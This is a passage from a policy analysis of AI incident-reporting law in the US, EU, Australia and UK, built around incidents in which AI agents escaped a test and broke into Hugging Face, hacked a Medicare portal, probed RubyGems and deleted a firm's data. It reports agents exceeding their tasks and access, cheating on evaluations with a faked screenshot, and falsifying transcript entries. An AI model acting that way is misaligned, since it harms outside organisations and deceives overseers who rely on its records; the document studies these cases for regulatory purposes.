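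Arnold and Llerena also want the laws to focus more on unreleased models, because developers often use their most capable models internally first and with fewer safeguards. California already asks large developers for confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They warn that companies have a reason to assess less if they must report only the risks they assess and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments.

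A wider duty to report would help little if reports stayed as brief as they are now. A date and a short summary would not show how strong the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, or how long OpenAI took to notice. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to update the reporting rules and investigate after a report. They would also let states share more of what they learn with the federal government, and the United States exchange information with allies such as the European Union, whose separate reporting duty may cover the same events.

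The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could produce too many reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. In one example, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt had to be reported, a state office could receive thousands of reports and overlook a serious one.

A broad duty could also penalise companies that look hard for problems. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not, so it will appear less safe. Investigators based demands for documents on OpenAI's own public account, which won't have encouraged other companies to be open. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, while editing their report, they considered whether it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, though they stood by their conclusions.

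Arnold and Llerena accept some of these concerns and suggest ways to reduce the burden. Companies could report most events periodically, in anonymised and aggregated form. For urgent events, they could send a simple notice first and a fuller account once the event is under control. METR proposed something similar after the breach. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly violate the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate only the most serious in depth.

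These arguments justify keeping most reports short and leaving out trivial events, but not waiting for an injury or for proof of catastrophic risk. For example, a law could require a brief notice whenever an agent under test enters another organisation's systems without permission. That condition is easy to check, and it would have covered the July breach but not the fake screenshot. It would have missed the warnings in May and June, which a periodic log could have recorded.

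### The federal position

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had already drafted an AI Incident Reporting Act before the breach. The Trump administration responded in the autumn with a nonbinding framework, in which OpenAI and other developers agreed to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits, as Duball reports. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies would still have to make the commitments more specific. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who played a large part in conceiving the commitments, called the framework "a start" and left open the possibility of binding rules.

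California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer could then follow the federal standard, but breaking it would still violate California law. A general promise of audits would probably not qualify, because it would not specify which incidents companies must report or when.

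Federal involvement would also help for practical reasons. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead when an incident threatens national security, because states often lack the expertise and resources. A report that stays in a state office with little authority may take up a company's time without helping anyone prevent the next incident.

### Investigations under existing law

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to OpenAI. They argued that the company might have broken existing consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve 11 kinds of records. They also asked it to stop this type of hacking test until it had shown it could run one safely, and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

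The letter had no power to stop the tests. Its factual basis was thin because the attorneys general relied on news reports and the two companies' early accounts. They wrote that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key, but METR's investigation later found that this was not the main motive. The demand to preserve records was still useful because it made it riskier for OpenAI to lose evidence before anyone could examine it.

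Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, which it announced on 24 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, contains 16 requests. The state asked OpenAI to name every employee involved in the test and everyone who had raised concerns about the safety or security of testing models, to describe its safety measures, and to hand over documents on other intrusions by its agents. It also asked for documents showing what anyone had lost. A report under SB 53 would need only four items and would not have to include any of this.

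The legal basis is less certain. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The main model in the breach was an internal prototype that no consumer had bought, and the known victims were technology companies and their users. Alabama might therefore need to show that OpenAI had misled customers about its safety precautions more generally. The announcement also accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight", which is a strong conclusion to publish at the start of an investigation.

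California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He argued that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models do not carry out cyberattacks, in testing or in use. Concern about the breach crossed party lines, since Bonta is a Democrat and the 15 attorneys general who signed the August letter are Republicans.

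At the federal level, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also holds people responsible for what AI tools do (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). For its investigation of the industry, the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives at the leading developers (Milwaukee Sun, *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*).

Ferguson's earlier reasoning could make a case over the breach harder to win. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson argued in his 2024 dissent on fake reviews that the FTC must prove substantial injury that people could not avoid before calling a practice unfair. Hugging Face could hardly have avoided the attack, but its losses appear to have been modest. The FTC might have a stronger case if the 100 notices reveal greater harm elsewhere, or if a company made false promises about safety.

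Investigators with subpoenas can obtain much more information than a reporting law provides, without settling whether an event meets a technical definition. But they have to know that something happened. In this case they knew because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI then admitted its part. If the agents had entered the systems of a company that had weaker monitoring or preferred to keep quiet, investigators might not have learned of the attack.

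### Open models and small deployers

The state laws also leave out most of the companies that use agents. Matias and Zhang argue in a policy memo on New York's law that the computation or money spent on training a model is a poor guide to the risk from an agent. They would also consider how independently the agent acts, which tools it has and where it works. A modest model with access to a hospital's records could do more damage than a far more capable one in a closed test.

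The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows a large gap in these laws. Anthropic, which made the model, is a frontier developer, but the deletion injured nobody and did not involve deceiving Anthropic. PocketOS used the agent and Railway hosted the data, but neither is a frontier developer, so neither had to report the deletion. American drone and vehicle rules extend the duty to drone pilots and companies that operate automated vehicles.

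Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose a further problem because their developers usually can't see what the models do on other people's computers and therefore can't report incidents. Matias and Zhang point to a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available models powered a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, its victims would probably be the first to notice.

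Matias and Zhang therefore want companies throughout the supply chain to report incidents, including those that develop, host, adapt or deploy a model. The July breach supports this idea. For several days, Hugging Face knew what the attacking agents had done but not who had made them, while OpenAI had records of its agents but had not connected them to the attack. If both companies had sent one authority sufficiently detailed technical reports, those reports could have helped link the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner.

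A reporting duty would also fall on companies that are useful in an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the work. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Reporting rules that made hosting or using open models too expensive could leave future victims with fewer ways to respond.

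Any wider system will need better methods as well as more reports. Matias and Zhang note that there are no agreed standards for describing or analysing AI incidents, so two companies' reports of the same event might not be comparable. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The falsified entries in OpenAI's transcripts are a real example, so incident reports should rely on records that the agent could not alter.

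The same paper proposes that governments make reporting less burdensome and set strong rules on conflicts of interest, because New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. These proposals are untested, and requiring a report for every failed agent would be a heavy burden on a firm the size of PocketOS, while a voluntary channel would be a much lighter one. California already has to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, and it could invite small firms to use the same form for lesser incidents such as deleted databases.

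## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

The Hugging Face breach probably did not meet any American state's definition of a critical safety incident, but OpenAI reported it to the European Union. The EU had legislated before the states. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Articles 55 and 73 of the EU's AI Act each impose a reporting duty, and both use the same definition of a serious incident.

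### Articles 55 and 73

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* explains. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that writes code or manages a company's files would normally fall outside Article 73, so the article would probably not have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's data.

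Under the text of the act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an event or fault involving an AI system counts as a serious incident if it causes any of these outcomes, whether directly or indirectly:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
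- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one, which requires an injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or only loosely described, and that companies have complained about the confusion.

The deadlines differ between the two articles. Article 55 requires providers only to report "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds specific limits, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists. The act itself sets the limits for Article 73, and a practical guide, *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, also gives them.

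| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
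| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

Both articles allow a provider to send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The code also requires an update every four weeks while a case is open.

Only the first duty has much practical effect now. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

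An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for systems built into products such as medical devices now start in August 2028. The amendment kept the act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so Article 73 may formally apply already. But the provisions that set the legal framework for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind before December 2027.

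### Was the breach a serious incident?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the disruption was reversible because its staff rebuilt the affected machines. However, the agents obtained some private data, and the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. The breach could therefore fall within the third category, but only if the data concerned identifiable people and somebody broke data protection law.

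Property is the most plausible category, though not an easy fit. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), whether harm to property is serious depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. The guidance does not address Article 55, but the definition is the same. Hugging Face lost staff time and had to replace credentials, but the agents left no lasting damage to its public models and datasets. By this standard, the harm was probably not serious.

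*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), a Lawfare article, concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The difficulty, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains, citing the article, is that the breach arguably led to none of the four outcomes, which include serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The case for a duty to report therefore depends on accepting the guidance or reading "property" broadly enough to cover a computer system that an intruder has entered and its owner has since repaired.

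Later incidents could easily be harder to fit within the act's definition of a serious incident. If an agent entered a company's network, read some files and left without damaging anything, even a broad reading of "property" might not cover it. A developer that has signed the code has agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, but one that has not signed could decline to report the incident and would have a respectable argument in court based on the act's wording. The EU could have settled the matter when it amended the act, but it left the definition unchanged. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

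### The exemption for testing

A second obstacle is that the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a model on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by Küsters from the German think tank cep, argues that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty, because OpenAI was testing the unreleased model internally.

There are several replies to this:

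- DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.
- Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.
- The Commission maintains that providers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

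The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, but its agents attacked a real company. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers disagree about how the provision applies when a model escapes a test that its developer meant to contain.

The Commission's position makes practical sense, because developers do much of their most dangerous testing before release. But the wording of the exemption counts against that position, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how far the AI Office's powers reach. The Commission has a better argument because the escape involved GPT-5.6 Sol than it would have if only unreleased models had been involved.

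### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, but made no formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, a registry where programmers download software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, describes the dispute. A week earlier, independent security researchers had written that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

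Soares's description of this as a failure to submit a report that the act required is too strong on the known facts. If OpenAI's account is right, there was nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw is a near miss, and the act's definition of a serious incident requires an actual outcome. Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

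The code of practice does cover near misses, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Companies that sign it must consider them when identifying risks and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. So an attempt on RubyGems could have obliged OpenAI to review its precautions without obliging it to tell the AI Office.

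Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, but Euractiv reported ten days later that it had not. Euractiv was in direct contact with the Commission, so its version is probably more reliable. Doubt about such a basic fact shows how little of the reporting system outsiders can see.

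The code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to make companies less reluctant to file. This may have made it easier for OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but the company had already described the breach in public and had little left to conceal. RubyGems was a better test of whether the duty reveals unknown incidents, and in that case the AI Office depended on outside researchers.

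### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their agents. Anthropic's case concerned three organisations whose systems its model had entered during tests.

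Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

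The formal step was a request for information, and the Commission has not opened proceedings against either company. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says that the EU is investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. "Investigation" is reasonable in everyday language, since officials are trying to find out what happened.

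On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the position on 6 December.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. A case on that basis would not depend on whether the breach was a serious incident. It would still have to overcome the exemption for testing, and the companies might object that the breaches happened before the AI Office could impose fines.

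The AI Office can also take stronger measures. It can evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. These options resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with requests for information near the base. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a market restriction by saying that it had shut down the model and now used another. He suggested that regulators instead require limits on a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. Such limits would suit test escapes much better than a recall, because a recall does nothing about a model that was never on sale.

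The AI Office will also need to check what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Cruise's incomplete crash reports in California are a good reason to take that request seriously.

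### Incidents with more than one cause

The Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73 on 26 September 2025. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes a single system causes each incident. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which is concerned with how AI systems interact.

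One of their examples is the German fuel market, where sellers' pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each algorithm may have worked as its provider intended, in which case no provider would have found a malfunction. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and the total value of shares briefly fell by nearly a trillion dollars.

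The criticism is sound, but these examples do not fully support it. Higher fuel prices and trading losses don't clearly fall into any of the four categories of harm, so new guidance alone would not make them reportable. The article's power grid example is more useful. Suppose several companies' AI systems help run a grid, one receives false data, and the others react in ways that spread an outage. The outage could count as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But under Article 73, the reporting deadline starts only once a provider has established a causal link to its own system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Each provider could reasonably suspect the others' systems, so perhaps none would report in time.

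The act's definition covers systems that lead to harm "indirectly", so the guidance could be improved by telling providers to report whenever their system may have contributed to harm, even if they can't yet say how much. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also want confidential channels for whistleblowers and a way for users, researchers and civil society groups to report incidents. These would help most when no single company can see the whole chain of events.

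The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. According to Uuk, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes business and civil society representatives, discussed AI agents in November 2026 as a possible subject for its future work. The delay to the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to improve the guidance before many companies have to follow it.

The Hugging Face breach was simpler in this respect. All of the hundreds of agents involved belonged to OpenAI, so once OpenAI had recognised them as its own, it was clear which company should report.

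### Compensation after harm

Reporting an incident does not compensate the people harmed, but they may be able to claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

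The directive would have done little for the early victims of AI agents. It compensates individuals, not companies, and covers the loss of data only if the data were not for professional use, so neither Hugging Face nor PocketOS could have claimed compensation. If an agent escapes during a test, the manufacturer can also argue that it did not want the product to leave its control. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want an escape to happen, or whether the authorities should examine what it did to prevent one.

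The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

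## Australia and the United Kingdom: new duties or existing law

When an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website in June 2026, Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report incidents. The agent is not known to have taken any personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. His government nevertheless promised mandatory safety rules and a new regulator, and is considering a new criminal offence. That autumn, British regulators told companies that existing law covered their agents.

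### The breach of the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes figures through a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is the fullest public account of the breach. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

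OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. It then hacked into the Medicare portal on 18 June (early morning on 19 June in Canberra).

The agent got the server to run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's internal code and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to get back in. Albanese said the agent had obtained no personal details. The government has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

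The agent also entered three other systems in June, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

This breach differed from the one at Hugging Face, where the agents first had to get out of a closed test. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the later review describes the agent's work as "an internet research task". The agent apparently had permission to use the web and broke into a site it was free to visit. Cutting it off from the internet would have prevented the breach but also made the task impossible.

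### Twelve weeks without a warning

OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded it by 12 August. The company waited another four weeks before telling the Australian government.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

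Albanese made the breach public, and his department published the terms of reference for a rapid review on 24 September. OpenAI apologised on 29 September, admitting that it "should have handled [its] response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The government had meanwhile ordered departments to urgently check the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

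The late warning may have been more dangerous than anything the agent did. The flaw was still there in September, so anyone else who found it during those 12 weeks could have used it, including someone looking for a way into other government systems.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of this problem, because deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour limit like New York's would have brought the warning forward by 26 days. OpenAI had not looked for a breach in the eight weeks before that, so only better monitoring of its agents could have saved that time. The government could also have saved several days by giving developers a dedicated contact, which requires no legislation.

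### What Australia has decided

The review covered reporting rules, coordination within government, AI companies' duties, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

Accepting the recommendations commits the government to less than it might seem. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Three recommendations bear directly on agents:

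- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers who come forward. The model is Australia's "Limited Use" rule, which largely prevents the government from using what a company volunteers about a cyber incident to build a regulatory case against it.
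- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for extreme breaches of regulation, a separate "failure to prevent" offence, or both. A company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

Albanese went further than the review on reporting. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports his promise, without quoting any conditions, that frontier AI companies operating in Australia will have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, allow independent evaluation of their models, and maintain security controls throughout development and use. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian described these three duties as under consideration, along with three more: managing serious risks from models, publishing safety frameworks,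 and keeping up with revised standards as the technology changes.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bound incident reporting | Albanese has promised it; the review only asked the government to consider it | A bill in 2027, with a definition of an incident and a deadline |
| Protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses | The government has agreed to explore options | A choice of option, and probably legislation |
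| "Failure to prevent" offence | The government has agreed to consider it | A decision on whether to proceed, then a bill |
| AI safety regulator with power to impose penalties | Announced | A bill in 2027 |
| The other five obligations | Announced or under consideration, depending on the account | A bill in 2027 |

The criminal offence is meant to deal with cases that hacking laws may not cover. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break into anything. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence would depend on the company's precautions instead. Britain and Australia already use this approach for bribery, where a company can be guilty of doing too little to stop someone acting for it from paying a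 bribe. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that no other country has such an offence for AI developers.

Much would depend on the meaning of "harmful conduct". It is unclear whether reading a server's settings would count. Reporters asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, and he did not answer directly.

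Recommendations 4 and 8 could also work against each other. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records, which no law required it to do. A company that might be prosecuted for what it finds has a reason not to search. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify in any protection for disclosure whether prosecutors could use the information.

### Why a minor breach led to a broad response

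This is partly because the government had already started work on AI legislation. In July, two months before it learned of the breach, it announced an Office of AI and a set of national AI standards. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) emphasised creative workers and data centres. Under the review's terms of reference, its findings would inform the standards. The breach therefore seems to have shifted an existing plan towards the safety of frontier models.

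It was still a change of direction, because in 2025 the government had abandoned a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on AI. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reported that the government had also scrapped a promised expert advisory body after spending almost $200,000 searching for members.

The breach also followed others, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) connects the announcement with growing unease about hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay angered ministers, who called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Under the arrangements that Fischer and Presta describe, companies decide how, when and what to report after an incident. OpenAI used that freedom to email a public inbox, and a government is likely to resent this more when the incident involves its own website.

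On 10 November, Albanese accepted that the direct implications were minor, but said that "in other areas there might be more serious implications". That is a fair point, since an agent that can run commands on a statistics server without a password might do the same on a server that holds patient records. But the breach is also evidence about the government's own security, since the agent exploited a flaw that Services Australia had not found. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the unpublished report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", which is hard to assess without the report.

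The breach supports some of the proposed measures much better than others. The case for a reporting duty is strong, because OpenAI knew about an open flaw in a government system for at least four weeks without disclosing it. The breach also supports security controls during development, because the agent was internal. Independent evaluation would have helped only if it covered internal models as well as those on sale. Published safety frameworks may be worthwhile, but the case for them rests on the growing abilities of AI models and depends little on this breach.

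The criminal offence is the measure most out of proportion to the harm done in June. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that the people in charge of AI companies need to face criminal liability because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. Ayres and Braithwaite's reasoning implies that milder sanctions should come first, and Australia has not yet imposed a reporting duty on a frontier developer or fined one for breaking such a duty.

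Other critics doubt that the government can carry out its plan. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian Computer Society, a professional body for technology workers, asked who would test the models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know that these people were competent. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to carry out the assessments. The society publishes Information Age and has an interest in seeing its members' skills recognised, but its question is a good one.

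The wording of the future reporting duty will matter more than its existence. The research organisation GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials have said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If the bill keeps Recommendation 3's wording, it would avoid that result, because an agent's behaviour could require a report even if nobody was hurt. But "misaligned behaviour" is a broad term and could bring in the many trivial reports that California's narrow definition keeps out.

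### The British regulators

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, turned its attention to AI agents on 8 October 2026. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), it had just finished examining how ten large AI developers handle personal data, and all ten had made or promised changes. The ICO then contacted several developers after reports that agents had bypassed safeguards. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

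The ICO also asked for evidence by 20 November on how organisations control their agents. Its questions covered six themes, including security, record-keeping and who counts as the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and so bears most of the legal duties. Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Heaton (2026) tells small firms in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that they, not the agent's developer, are mainly responsible for the data when their agent emails customers or updates records.

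On 30 October, the ICO issued a joint statement with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The four work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers. In the regulators' view, a company that offers an agent remains responsible for it even when the agent chooses the steps.

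The regulators then wrote to ministers to tell them what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. In the letter, published on 16 November (DRCF, 2026), they complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". A week later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for agents in financial services, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

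Neither the joint statement nor the letter creates a new offence or reporting duty. No single breach prompted them the way the Medicare breach prompted Australia's review. Britain did have its own incident in July, when an agent attacked outsiders during a test by the government's AI Security Institute. The British regulators were responding mainly to a rising number of users, and the DRCF said it acted because more people would soon be using personal agents. The ICO was also responding to reports of agents' behaviour.

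### Speed, certainty and reach

Britain's approach is faster. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could write to developers as soon as it heard about agents getting round safeguards, and it can already fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking data protection law. Australia's new duties will not bind anyone until parliament passes a bill, which the government does not plan to introduce before 2027.

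Existing British law includes a reporting duty that covers some harms from agents. Organisations must report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and a breach includes accidental loss as well as theft. If an agent deleted a British car rental firm's bookings, as one did at PocketOS, the firm might well have to report it, which none of the American state laws would require.

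It is unclear which approach gives companies more certainty. British firms know which laws apply but not always how. For example, the ICO is asking who counts as the controller of an agent's data. The planned code should help. Australia could eventually offer clearer rules, with a fixed deadline and a list of duties, but the 18 recommendations don't yet specify details such as which incidents developers will have to report or how quickly.

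The ICO has had some success with foreign developers. Nine of the ten companies that made or promised changes are based abroad, including China's DeepSeek. British data protection law applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the United Kingdom, and companies that want British customers have a reason to cooperate. Australia's rules would cover frontier companies "operating in Australia", which should include OpenAI. They might not cover a developer with no business there, even if its agent broke into an Australian website. In either country, investigators would need records that a foreign developer probably keeps abroad.

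The larger weakness of the British approach is its limited scope. The joint statement and the letter are about products that companies offer to consumers, but the Medicare agent was internal and had no customers. Data protection law would barely have applied either, since the agent apparently handled no personal data. Existing British law deals best with deployed agents, while Australia's proposals are aimed mostly at the developers of frontier models, so a government could adopt both approaches.

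British critics want their government to do so. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including mandatory incident reporting, official access to models, enforceable containment during development, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee, which has members from three parties, argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the recent incidents have damaged that trust.

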